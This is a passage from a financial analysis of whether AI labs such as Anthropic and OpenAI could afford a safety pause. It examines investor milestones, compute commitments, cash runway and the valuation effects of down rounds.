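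Whether Anthropic could still draw the money depends on targets that outsiders cannot see, because Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out the revenue figures in the published contracts. If the target for September 2027 were $60 billion, a lab that had only stopped training would meet it, and one that had withdrawn half its products would miss it by $0.7 billion. If the target were $80 billion, a lab with flat sales would miss it even with every product available. A training pause could therefore make a lab miss targets that rise steeply each year, but would matter little if the targets were modest. Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past, but that doesn't settle the question, because it didn't say by how much and the later targets may be higher.

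The rule that allowed Anthropic to withhold these figures covers only information that is not material and that the company treats as private or confidential. Anthropic has therefore judged that investors don't need the exact targets. That judgement would be odd if missing a target could seriously harm the company, but a disclosure decision is weak evidence of how it would behave in a pause.

### Amazon's capacity steps

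Amazon has promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in installments of $5 billion. Zinner reports that each installment becomes available when Anthropic meets a milestone for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. When Anthropic draws the money after the public offering, Amazon receives shares in return.

Whether a pause could delay the money depends on how the milestone defines capacity. If it counts chips that Amazon has delivered, neither kind of pause has to affect it, since builders can finish a data centre while a lab's researchers work on a safety problem. If it counts chips that Anthropic is using, a training pause could delay the money, unless the company moved the idle chips to serving customers or testing models. Withdrawing a popular product could have a larger effect, because it would free up chips that no customer then needed.

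Rijo says the supplier financing in general depends partly on how many chips arrive, which favours the first reading. But Anthropic also blacked out the capacity units tied to Amazon's money, so the exact test is unknown. If the payment depends on deliveries, Amazon can delay it by building slowly, even if Anthropic never pauses.

A lab that expected a long pause might want to take fewer chips. It could ask Amazon to postpone a delivery, which would save the cost of running the chips but also delay the next $5 billion. Anthropic also has little room to cut its orders. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that the company's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, owed whether or not it uses the capacity.

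The October terms may not be final, because Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November, two days before the shares began trading.

### Amazon's $35 billion for OpenAI

Amazon agreed in early 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by 31 March and the other $35 billion later. GeekWire, a technology news site, read the contract that Amazon filed with the US securities regulator and found two events that would oblige Amazon to pay the $35 billion.

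Two events would require Amazon to buy all the remaining OpenAI shares it had agreed to buy. If OpenAI filed confidentially to go public and notified Amazon, Amazon had to buy them within four weeks of the notice or five business days of OpenAI's public filing, whichever came later. Amazon also had to pay within five business days of a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition is left out of the public version of the contract. Amazon could choose to pay at any time. If neither event had happened by the end of 2028, the obligation would lapse.

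The Verge and other outlets guessed that the hidden event was the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a loose term for AI that can match or exceed human reasoning across a wide range of tasks. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI already had a clause about AGI. Altman seemed to reject the idea when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." Read literally, his answer rules out a deal that would end with AGI but not one that would pay out when AGI is reached, so it doesn't quite refute the guess.

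The guess matters because a pause would affect a capability milestone in the opposite way from a revenue target. A three-month training pause would delay the model needed to unlock the money, but a three-month deployment hold might not delay the payment at all if OpenAI only had to build the model, not sell it. With $35 billion at stake, OpenAI's managers would have had a strong reason to keep training, perhaps just as the model was becoming dangerous.

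A pause in training would interfere less with a stock market listing, because lawyers and accountants can prepare the documents while training is stopped. The company would still have to tell investors about any pause that mattered to them. Withdrawing a main product would interfere more, because few companies would sell shares to the public while their sales were falling.

Because of the 2028 deadline, the financial effect of a pause would have depended heavily on when OpenAI planned to file publicly. If it had planned the filing for early 2027, a three-month pause would have delayed the $35 billion by three months at most. If it had planned the filing for November 2028, the same pause would have pushed the filing past the deadline, and Amazon could have kept the whole sum. A twelve-month revenue target works more gradually, since one bad quarter only reduces the total.

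Amazon had paid in full by the summer of 2026. OpenAI had filed its confidential draft in June but had not filed publicly, so the listing deadline had probably not arrived. That suggests either that OpenAI reached the hidden milestone or that Amazon chose to pay early. Amazon had therefore already paid when Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, partly to make time for safety work. If Amazon had still been waiting for the listing, his decision might have delayed $35 billion until 2027.

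A lab could also lose such money through a related contract. Amazon's promise would have ended if its collaboration agreement with OpenAI had ended. That agreement is private, but the companies announced that they would jointly build software for running AI agents on Amazon's cloud, and that OpenAI would develop customised models for Amazon's products. A training pause might not have delayed the software, but holding back the customised models could have been a serious breach, depending on how the agreement defined one. The published contract omits its own definition of a material breach and the events that could cancel the $35 billion.

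### Money for a change of structure

OpenAI's investors had earlier tied their money to a legal reorganisation. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, a non-profit still controlled the company and investors' returns were capped. Press reports described terms that would let investors take their money back, or renegotiate, if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. These terms worked more like a covenant than a milestone, because OpenAI already had the cash and could lose it.

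In spring 2025, SoftBank led a funding round for OpenAI worth up to $40 billion. Investors paid $10 billion first and held back the rest. SoftBank announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised by 31 December. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation controlled by its non-profit in October, and SoftBank completed its investment in December.

Neither kind of pause would have directly affected this condition much. Lawyers and state officials can agree on a company's structure while its computers are idle, and the condition did not require a better model or higher sales. It is therefore a partial counterexample to the premise that a lab's money depends on growth or progress, since up to half of the $40 billion depended on neither. The deadline still carried some risk, because a serious safety problem that summer would have taken up the time of the executives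 negotiating the reorganisation. With a three-month delay, OpenAI would have missed the deadline and could have lost $20 billion.

### After a missed milestone

If a company misses a milestone, the investor is no longer obliged to provide the money but, as Bienz and Hirsch note, the two sides can still negotiate new terms. *Milestone Based Investing*, a post on the venture capital blog AVC, argues that the usual problem with milestones in young companies is that plans change. The two sides then have to renegotiate, or the founder ends up chasing the wrong goals to get the money. It favors smaller, more frequent rounds.

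More frequent rounds would not obviously help a lab that wants to pause, since it would have to explain itself to investors more often. But milestones limit whom the lab can renegotiate with. Only Amazon can excuse Anthropic from one of Amazon's milestones, whereas in a new round Anthropic could turn to other investors.

Amazon and Google would have reasons to be lenient if Anthropic missed a milestone. Both own shares in the company and sell it computing power, so they would lose money if it got into serious trouble. But they could also ask for something in return, such as a larger order for chips. To avoid that, a lab might release a model a few weeks early if the next payment was close and the safety work was nearly finished.

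A lab that has met the milestone is in a much stronger position. Under Amazon's contract with OpenAI, either company could ask a court to make the other carry out its promise, and damages could reach the full unpaid amount. But the contract's redactions cover conditions that OpenAI had to satisfy before Amazon bought the remaining shares. If one of those concerned the state of OpenAI's business, a pause might have given Amazon a reason to refuse.

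### Whether the labs need the money

These milestones matter only if losing the money would hurt. Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic at most $35 billion that it hasn't yet drawn. On the figures given earlier, its offering and the private sale of shares left it with nearly $250 billion, about seven times as much. It could lose the full $35 billion during a three-month pause and still pay its staff and suppliers. It had also gone months without using any of the remaining $20 billion available from Google. So the milestones are a poor reason to think Anthropic couldn't afford a short pause.

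Money that Google or Amazon has promised but not yet paid could still protect Anthropic against financing risk, by keeping it going if other investors withdrew. But Google's money might be unavailable when Anthropic needed it most, since a fall in demand for AI could lower Anthropic's revenue and frighten other investors at the same time. Amazon's would be more dependable, as long as the chips kept arriving.

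How much Anthropic would lose by missing a milestone also depends on the price of the money. Anthropic must give up shares or take on debt to draw it, and it blacked out several of the prices at which that debt turns into shares. If those prices are well below the market price, Anthropic would do better to sell shares to the public, and would lose little by missing a milestone. If they are above it, the promised money it hasn't drawn is worth more than it looks.

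OpenAI needed its $35 billion more. The sum would cover about nine months of the cash burn it expects in 2026. If the $130 billion on OpenAI's balance sheet includes that money, the company would have had $95 billion without it, which would last 25 months at that rate instead of 35. That is still plenty for a three-month pause, but the money would have been hard to replace. In the autumn, OpenAI had trouble finding even $20 billion on the terms it wanted.

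If a younger lab receives 80 per cent of its money at the start, roughly what the medians in Kaplan and Strömberg's sample suggest, it might need the remaining fifth to pay salaries. The German evidence suggests that milestones are also most common where companies have no other source of funding. A small lab with one investor and one unfinished model is therefore more likely than OpenAI or Anthropic to have its next payment tied to a milestone, and much less able to do without it.

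## Compute bills that continue during a pause

A lab still has to pay its bills during a pause, even if its investors don't pay the next instalment. More than half of Anthropic's spending goes on computing power, and much of that is committed under *take-or-pay* contracts, in which the buyer promises a minimum payment even if it doesn't use the service.

Suppose a lab has revenue of $1 billion a month and spends $600 million of it on computing, half to serve customers and half to train new models. If it withdraws products that bring in half its revenue, its revenue falls by $500 million a month. If it rents chips by the hour, it can return the ones that served those products and save $150 million a month. If it only stops training, it can save $300 million a month. Under a take-or-pay contract, it saves nothing in either case because it must keep paying for the idle chips.

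A take-or-pay compute contract adds no new bill when a lab pauses, but it prevents savings that would have helped to pay for the pause. Most other running costs are easier to cut. Over a few months, a lab can stop hiring, advertise less and put off moving to a bigger office.

Labs accept these terms because they must order computing power long before they need it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said the company plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times in ten. That leaves some margin for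 a training pause that slows sales. The plan is less informative about a withdrawal, because a forecast of weak demand presumably still assumes the company has something to sell.

### Anthropic's minimum payments

Anthropic has promised minimum payments to three cloud companies. Sean lists them from the amended filing of 2 November and spreads each one evenly over its contract:

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
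|---|---:|---|---:|
| Google | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7bn |

A week earlier, in its October filing, Anthropic had put Google's minimum at about $114.5 billion.

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Zinner reports that Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon or Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement for capacity that Microsoft never delivered. Anthropic's decision to stop work for safety reasons is not one of these grounds.

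A short pause might still cost less than the table implies. Amazon's minimum covers ten years, and three months is 2.5 per cent of that. If Anthropic can make up a shortfall at any time before 2036, it could use fewer chips during a pause and more afterwards, and owe nothing extra. It could not make up the shortfall this way if the contract sets a minimum for each quarter or year.

The three minimums are a fraction of Anthropic's total commitments. In its 10 November filing, the company reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, up from $895.4 billion eight days earlier. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story on KSL about the confidential draft, had reported commitments of at least $518 billion with six partners. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the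 rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic may never have to pay some of this money. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) finds that about $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion total belongs to arrangements that somebody can end, or that depend on conditions such as the supplier raising its own finance. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's deal with Lambda, one of its suppliers, ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on a building. But only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due before October 2027, so these terms would give Anthropic little relief in a pause that began soon.

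The yearly bill also rises steeply. If Anthropic pays $70.7 billion in the first year and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, its payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year. A three-month pause in 2029 would therefore leave Anthropic paying for far more idle capacity than one in early 2027.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its amended filing that it may "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. If this led to a pause, it would come while Anthropic's bills were still comparatively small.

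### SpaceXAI's shorter notice

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are easier to leave. Zinner reports that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on them over terms that run into 2029. The cost should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, when Anthropic expects to have all the capacity. That is more than it would pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined if it spread the minimum payments it owes them evenly.

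Neither side can cancel the two agreements during an initial period, which ends in January 2027 for one and in March for the other. After that, either company can leave on 90 days' written notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic could be out of the first agreement by early April and the second by the end of May.

Being able to end the contracts on notice helps only with a long pause. If Anthropic stopped training in January 2027 and resumed in April, it would have paid for all three months before either contract could end. It would also have to find replacement capacity elsewhere. In a year-long pause, giving notice at the first opportunity would save more than $20 billion.

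SpaceXAI can also give notice. If it did so during a pause, Anthropic would save money at once but might be short of chips when it resumed. SpaceX has a strong reason not to give notice, because one unnamed customer paid it $5.0 billion in the third quarter, 34.5 per cent of its revenue. Cape Fear Advisors cite a Bloomberg report that this customer is Anthropic. If so, SpaceX would probably rather lower its price than lose Anthropic's business.

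The SpaceXAI contracts may also explain part of Anthropic's bill for the coming year. Cape Fear Advisors attribute about $45.8 billion of the $69.8 billion in the 2 November filing to longer-term commitments, and another $4.3 billion is conditional or terminable. The remaining $19.7 billion is roughly what SpaceXAI would charge from October 2026 until the earliest dates Anthropic could leave. If the remainder consists of those charges, the $69.8 billion excludes everything Anthropic would owe SpaceXAI by staying longer.

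### Paying Broadcom in notes

Anthropic has also promised to lease $125.2 billion of Google-designed AI chips, known as TPUs, over five years. Broadcom, which developed the chips with Google, supplies the equipment. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, another Reuters story, describes an unusual arrangement in which Broadcom will accept notes (written promises to pay later) in place of up to $42 billion in rent, about a third of the total.

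Rijo reports that the notes cover only the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes under the lease, so Anthropic can't use them to raise cash. At an average rent of $25 billion a year, they would last about 20 months. They could make a pause easier by letting Anthropic keep its cash while the rent was due. Broadcom may later be able to exchange the notes for Anthropic shares, in which case existing shareholders would bear part of the cost.

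Notes issued in normal conditions carry 9 per cent interest a year. Anthropic doesn't pay this in cash either, because Broadcom adds it to the debt every quarter. At that rate, rent of $10 billion would become a debt of $13.1 billion after three years. Notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13 per cent, and the same rent would become $14.7 billion.

The name suggests that this period begins when Anthropic breaks a promise to Broadcom and ends when it remedies the breach. A training pause would not obviously break a promise, as long as Anthropic accepted the chips and kept up its payments. A pause that left it unable to pay would be much more dangerous. Anthropic warns in its filing that certain failures to pay or perform could make much of the lease due at once and limit its use of the notes. It could then lose its means of postponing the rent when it most needed to do so. Anthropic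 has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and may have to add more.

Other parties besides Broadcom would lose if Anthropic stopped paying. In October 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion of financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom is supporting the equipment's resale value up to the amount of the first-lien loans, which have first claim on the equipment. If the chips had to go to someone else at a low price, Broadcom would therefore absorb losses that those lenders would otherwise bear.

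This arrangement may make it harder for a lab to delay payment by a few months. Google could let a customer pay late with little effect on its finances. A company that exists to own chips and rent them out has its own lenders to pay, and probably can't accept late payment unless they agree. Broadcom has more reason to help because it stands to lose from a forced resale.

### When one missed payment leads to others

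Many loan contracts contain a *cross-default* clause, which lets the lender treat the borrower's default on another contract as a default on the loan. Suppose a lab has borrowed $10 billion from a bank and has never missed a payment. If the lab then fails to pay $1 billion of chip rent, the clause lets the bank demand its $10 billion back immediately, even though no loan payment was due that month. The lab would then be short $11 billion instead of $1 billion.

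Anthropic similarly warns investors that failing to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere, bring forward debt repayments and endanger its access to computing infrastructure (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Google's remaining investment depends partly on conditions in Anthropic's computing contracts with other companies, so trouble with a supplier might cut off that money too.

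A pause would set this off only if Anthropic also missed a payment or broke some other promise, and a company with plenty of cash can avoid missing payments. But a lab with six months of cash left can't safely pause for six months, because suppliers and lenders will start protecting themselves well before the cash runs out. Banks might also refuse to let the lab draw on an unused credit line when it wanted the money.

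Some creditors can collect without asking for cash. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic. Zinner reports that when the loans fall due, Amazon may choose to subtract them from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. If that happened during a pause, some of Anthropic's remaining income would go directly to repaying debt.

### Customers are less tightly bound

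Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers much more than its customers have committed to pay Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 per cent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay based on usage. Many of them can use less or leave with little or no notice.

At the end of June 2026, customers had signed up for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered. That is less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate, and about 4 per cent of the minimum payments Anthropic owes the three cloud providers. Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering lower prices to customers who sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

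Such contracts would give Anthropic steadier income during a training pause, since customers would have to keep paying for the existing models even if a rival released a better one. They would help less if Anthropic withdrew a model, because it could hardly charge customers for something it refused to supply, and some might claim compensation.

In September, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent. Businesses that are free to increase their spending that quickly can presumably cut it quickly too, though many will have built Claude into their daily work and would need time to replace it.

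A narrower restriction would lose fewer customers. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If it could identify and cut off only those customers, a few weeks' sales would cover the loss.

### How long Anthropic's cash would last

Anthropic held $131.9 billion on 30 September 2026, with $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. The public offering and the private share sale brought the total to $249.5 billion before fees.

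The following estimate of how long this would last is deliberately simple:

- It ignores everything Anthropic has earned and spent since September, as well as fees, tax and interest.
- Sales stay at the third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion a quarter, except for what the pause removes.
- Costs other than computing stay at about $5.7 billion a quarter. This leaves out a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which used no cash, but it probably still counts some pay in shares.
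- Anthropic raises no new money, borrows nothing from its $14.8 billion of unused credit and doesn't pay Broadcom in notes.
- It cannot postpone or resell any capacity, and no missed promise sets off a cross-default.

The table shows the number of months until the cash is gone. The first two columns spread the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft evenly. The first has no other computing bills, and the second adds only $3.1 billion a month for SpaceXAI. The last column uses all the commitments Anthropic lists, which are $70.7 billion in the first year and an average of $117 billion a year after that.

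| What Anthropic does | Three clouds | Three clouds and SpaceXAI | All listed commitments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stops training, keeps all products on sale | No limit | 114 | 49 |
| Withdraws its newest model and loses half its revenue | 131 | 50 | 33 |
| Withdraws all products | 53 | 32 | 25 |

The 131 months is not a realistic forecast, because by then Anthropic would long since have been paying Broadcom and others, and a company that had lost half its sales for a decade would have closed or changed beyond recognition. The first two columns mainly show how much the SpaceXAI contracts matter. If a lab only stops training, it slowly loses money with those contracts but gains about $0.9 billion a month without them.

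The last column is a better guide, though probably a pessimistic one, because it includes conditional deals that may fall through. But Zinner reports that Anthropic's table of commitments omits another $125 billion to $150 billion of chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. The column also assumes that sales stay flat, although they might fall in a long training pause as customers move to better models.

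A delay to a model that isn't yet on sale belongs in the first row.

Even in the harshest case in the table, Anthropic's cash would last about two years. If it withdrew all its products for three months, it would lose $17.0 billion in sales, equal to 7 per cent of its cash. If it lost half its sales over the same period, the loss would be $8.5 billion. Without the money from the listing, it could still have kept all its products off the market for 15 months. The first premise, that the lab needs money it does not yet hold, is therefore false for Anthropic in a pause of a few months, and very probably false in a pause of a year.

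The premise becomes more plausible over several years, even if Anthropic never pauses. Between October 2027 and the end of 2030, its listed commitments and other costs would total about $140 billion a year, roughly twice its annual sales at the third-quarter rate. The company says in its filing that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. It could get through a pause without growth, but it needs growth to pay for the chips it has ordered for afterwards.

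That makes lost growth the largest possible cost of a training pause. Cape Fear Advisors project Anthropic's revenue over the next four quarters at $81.7 billion if growth slows and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. The $112 billion difference is more than six times what Anthropic would lose by selling nothing for three months. A short pause is unlikely to cost Anthropic the whole difference, and growth may slow anyway. But if a pause cost even a sixth of it, it would be as expensive as selling nothing for three months.

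### Finding work for idle chips

A training pause would free a large part of Anthropic's computing power. *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts first-half spending on compute and infrastructure at $8.9 billion. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers in the same period at $2.4 billion. If all of that went on computing, about 73 per cent of compute and infrastructure spending went on uses other than serving customers, mostly research and training. Kahn also gives a figure of $9.7 billion for research computing, but that exceeds the company's entire compute expense, so it probably includes other research costs.

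The easiest use for the spare chips would be to serve customers. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing power that it rented at short notice, which it says costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. It already plans to replace this short-term capacity as its own dedicated chips arrive. It could do so sooner by pausing training, if its software ran well on the chips it kept. Replacing all of it would save about $20 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, but only after the notice periods ended.

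If Anthropic kept the extra capacity instead, it could lower prices or relax limits on use. Either change would bring in more money only if customers wanted more of the existing models. Neither would help a lab that had withdrawn its main product, which would have even more idle chips and no customers to use them.

Safety research needs computing power too. The engineers would have to test the dangerous model, try to repair it and test it again, possibly using chips the lab had already paid for. This research would bring in no money, but it might shorten the pause. Some of it involves training models, so a lab that had promised to stop all training would need to say whether repairs counted as training.

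Reselling the capacity could bring in more, if the contracts allowed it. The price would depend on which other labs had paused. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and others might pay well for its chips, but Anthropic would then be reducing the cost of its pause by helping a competitor train its next model faster. If several labs stopped together, there would be many chips for sale and few buyers.

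Lenders appear to see the chips' resale price as a serious risk. Broadcom had to back that price for the $63 billion financing, even though chips are scarce now. A lab would be unwise to count on recovering most of its money by selling chips, especially if it had to sell quickly.

### OpenAI's larger and less visible commitments

By at least one count, OpenAI has signed computing contracts worth more than Anthropic's. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts at face value and puts OpenAI's at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. The count includes deals at their upper limits, though they may end up smaller, and its total for Anthropic is well below the $900.9 billion in the company's own filing. It is therefore more useful for comparing the two labs than for estimating what either will pay.

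About $300 billion of OpenAI's total is with Oracle and $250 billion is with Microsoft. Amazon has $248 billion in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If $110 billion of that is Anthropic's minimum, the other $138 billion is OpenAI's. OpenAI's total is about half of the $1.4 trillion reported at the start of 2026, perhaps because that figure included plans OpenAI had not yet contracted for.

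Outsiders know more about Anthropic's right to cancel its contracts than about OpenAI's. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. The cancellation terms of most of OpenAI's contracts are undisclosed because the company has not yet filed publicly for a listing. Those terms could be looser than Anthropic's or just as strict.

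Even without those terms, outsiders can roughly estimate OpenAI's runway. At the rate it expects to burn cash in 2026, its reported $130 billion would last about 35 months if it stopped training but kept selling its products. Its sales bring in about $4.2 billion a month, so the money would last 22 months if it lost half its sales and 16 months if it withdrew all its products. These estimates assume its costs stay the same and it raises no more money. At the higher burn it has projected for 2028, all three periods would be much shorter.

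Like Anthropic, OpenAI could afford a pause of three months, or even a year, without new money, as long as its cash is available to spend. But it has less to spare than Anthropic, and it was spending far more than it earned even with all its products on the market. It will need investors within a few years whether it pauses or not, and a pause that reduced its revenue would make it need them sooner. If its contracts let it postpone deliveries, it could delay that need by taking fewer chips.

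## What happens when a company's valuation falls

A lab with enough cash for a long pause can still lose much of its valuation, because investors pay for profits they expect years from now. If it then sells new shares at a lower price than in its previous round, the sale is called a *down round*. The lab gives up more of the company for each dollar it raises, and some investors have contracts that pass part of their loss on to founders and staff.

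### How a down round shifts ownership

Suppose the founders and staff of a lab hold 80 million shares, and investors hold another 20 million that they bought at $10 each. The lab now needs $100 million. At $10 a share, it would issue 10 million new shares, and founders and staff would keep 72.7 per cent of the company. At $5 a share, it would have to issue 20 million, and they would keep 66.7 per cent.

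The earlier investors may have *anti-dilution protection*, which gives them more shares if the company later sells shares more cheaply. They can exchange their preferred shares for ordinary ones at a "conversion price", which starts at the $10 they paid. A down round lowers that price, so each preferred share turns into more than one ordinary share. The milder form of protection uses a weighted average:

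new price = old price × (A + B) / (A + C)

A is the number of shares before the round, B is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and C is the number it buys at the new price. Here the new conversion price is $10 × (100 + 10) / (100 + 20), or about $9.17, so the investors' 20 million shares convert into 21.8 million. A *full ratchet* cuts the conversion price to $5 whatever the size of the round, so the same 20 million shares convert into 40 million.

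| Protection for earlier investors | Founders and staff | Earlier investors | New investors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Weighted average | 65.7% | 17.9% | 16.4% |
| Full ratchet | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |

The full ratchet also dilutes the new investors, who thought they were buying a sixth of the company and end up with a seventh. If they insist on a sixth, the share price has to fall to $3.75. That gives the earlier investors still more shares and leaves founders and staff with half the company.

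In this example, though, the founders and staff lose far more from the lower price than from the contract. Their shares were worth $800 million at $10 each and are worth $400 million at $5. If the company is worth $600 million after the round, they lose another $6 million under weighted-average protection or $57 million under a full ratchet.

Dilution matters even less to a company that sells only a small part of itself. If OpenAI raised $20 billion at half its March valuation of $852 billion, the new investors would get 4.5 per cent of the company instead of 2.3 per cent. If its earlier investors have weighted-average protection, they would get about 2.3 per cent more shares. A full ratchet would be much worse, because it would double the number of shares held by everyone who had paid the March price.

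Economic theory gives a reason to avoid strong anti-dilution protection. Repullo and Suarez (2003), in *Venture Capital Finance*, model a project that needs effort from both the founder and the investor. After bad news, the project is worth less and whoever pays for the next stage needs a large share of it, which leaves the founder with little reason to work. If both sides can see the bad news but couldn't prove it in court, the best initial contract gives the earlier investor no share when prospects are poor and a growing share as they improve. Anti-dilution protection does the reverse by increasing the earlier investor's share when the valuation falls. It would take the most from a lab's founders and staff just when the lab needed them to stay and fix a dangerous model.

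### Who collects first

A *liquidation preference* is the fixed sum that preferred shareholders collect first when a company is sold or closed. A "1x" preference equals the investor's original payment. In the example without anti-dilution protection, investors have put in $300 million. If a buyer pays $400 million for the company, the investors collect $300 million under 1x preferences, and founders and staff get $100 million for their two-thirds of the shares. If the new investors had negotiated a 2x preference, founders and staff would get nothing.

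Most venture deals use the milder terms. Cooley's *Record $85.7 Billion Invested; Up Rounds Remain Strong* (2026), a law firm's report on its own deals in the second quarter, found a 1x preference in 95.8 per cent of them. In 96.4 per cent, the preferred shares were "nonparticipating", meaning investors must choose between their preference and their percentage of the sale price. Holders of participating shares can collect both.

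These rights make a company's headline valuation misleading. The usual calculation multiplies the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, as if an employee's ordinary share were worth as much as an investor's protected one. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) read the legal charters of 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They estimated what each class of shares would receive in a range of possible sales and listings, and used this to calculate the company value at which the price the latest investors paid would be fair.

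On average, the reported valuations were 48 per cent above fair value, and the ordinary shares were overvalued by 56 per cent. Almost half of the companies were worth less than $1 billion. Unusual terms account for only part of the gap. In Gornall and Strebulaev's example of a $100 million investment on standard terms, a headline valuation of $1 billion corresponds to a fair value of $771 million. A 2x preference would reduce the fair value to a little over $500 million.

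The estimates rely on assumptions about how much a company's value might swing, but in the standard example the overvaluation stays between 26 and 31 per cent across a wide range of them. If someone bought the median company for a quarter of its latest valuation, the latest investors would get all their money back, while each ordinary share would receive 91 per cent less than each share those investors hold. So if a pause ended in a forced sale, staff with ordinary shares could lose nearly all the value of their shares.

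### How often prices fall

Down rounds are fairly rare at present. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026), which draws on companies that use Carta's software to track their shares, puts them at 11.4 per cent of rounds in the first quarter of 2026, down from a peak of 22 per cent in 2023. Cooley found 12.1 per cent in the second quarter. Down rounds were less common among companies past their early rounds, where more than 95 per cent of financings that quarter were at a higher price than before, according to a report by the law firm Wilson Sonsini summarised by EACCNY (2026), a transatlantic business chamber.

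These figures cover only companies that raised money, so a company that waits for a better market, or closes because nobody will invest, does not count as a down round. Prices look weaker when companies go public or get acquired. In the third quarter of 2026, 10 of the 15 unicorns that did so were valued at less than in their last private financing, according to EconoTimes' *Most Unicorn Exit Valuations Were Below Latest Private Financing Valuations* (2026). The sample is small, but the result fits Gornall and Strebulaev's view that private valuations tend to be too high.

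*Pay-to-play* terms, which are among the harsher ones, have become more common even as most prices rise. They penalise existing investors who don't contribute to a new round, often by converting their preferred shares into ordinary ones, which carry no liquidation preference or anti-dilution protection. The proportion of Cooley's deals with such a term rose from 7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 8.4 per cent in the second and a record 11.1 per cent in the third. In that third quarter, 87.5 per cent of its deals were at a higher price than the company's previous round (Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026)).

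Pay-to-play terms could help a lab that has paused. Fluck and colleagues observed that existing investors who refuse to join a round frighten others away, and these terms discourage refusal by removing protections from investors who don't take part. The terms don't raise the price, however, and an investor with no spare cash loses its protections even if it supports the pause.

A lower valuation can also do harm by itself. Outsiders who can't read a lab's safety tests may take a fall in its valuation as evidence that the lab is in trouble. A business that was about to build its software around the lab's models might choose a rival instead, and a lender might ask for a higher interest rate. Lower sales and more expensive loans would then justify some of the fall, even if investors had initially been wrong about the pause.

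### What a pause does to a valuation built on growth

Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the private-market data company PitchBook, calculated the financial results needed to justify the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's May round. For investors to earn 12 per cent a year, Anthropic would need to produce free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030. At the profit margins Rolfes considered plausible for a mature business, that would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion.

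Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $50 billion, so it had to grow by 62 to 73 per cent a year for four years. That would be slower than its recent growth, but Rolfes notes that no software company of this size has sustained such a rate.

If a three-month pause delayed all of Anthropic's future profits by three months and changed nothing else, the company would be worth 2.8 per cent less, or about $27 billion, assuming a required return of 12 per cent a year. Few shareholders would sell in a panic over a loss of that percentage. A year's delay would reduce the company's value by 10.7 per cent, or about $103 billion.

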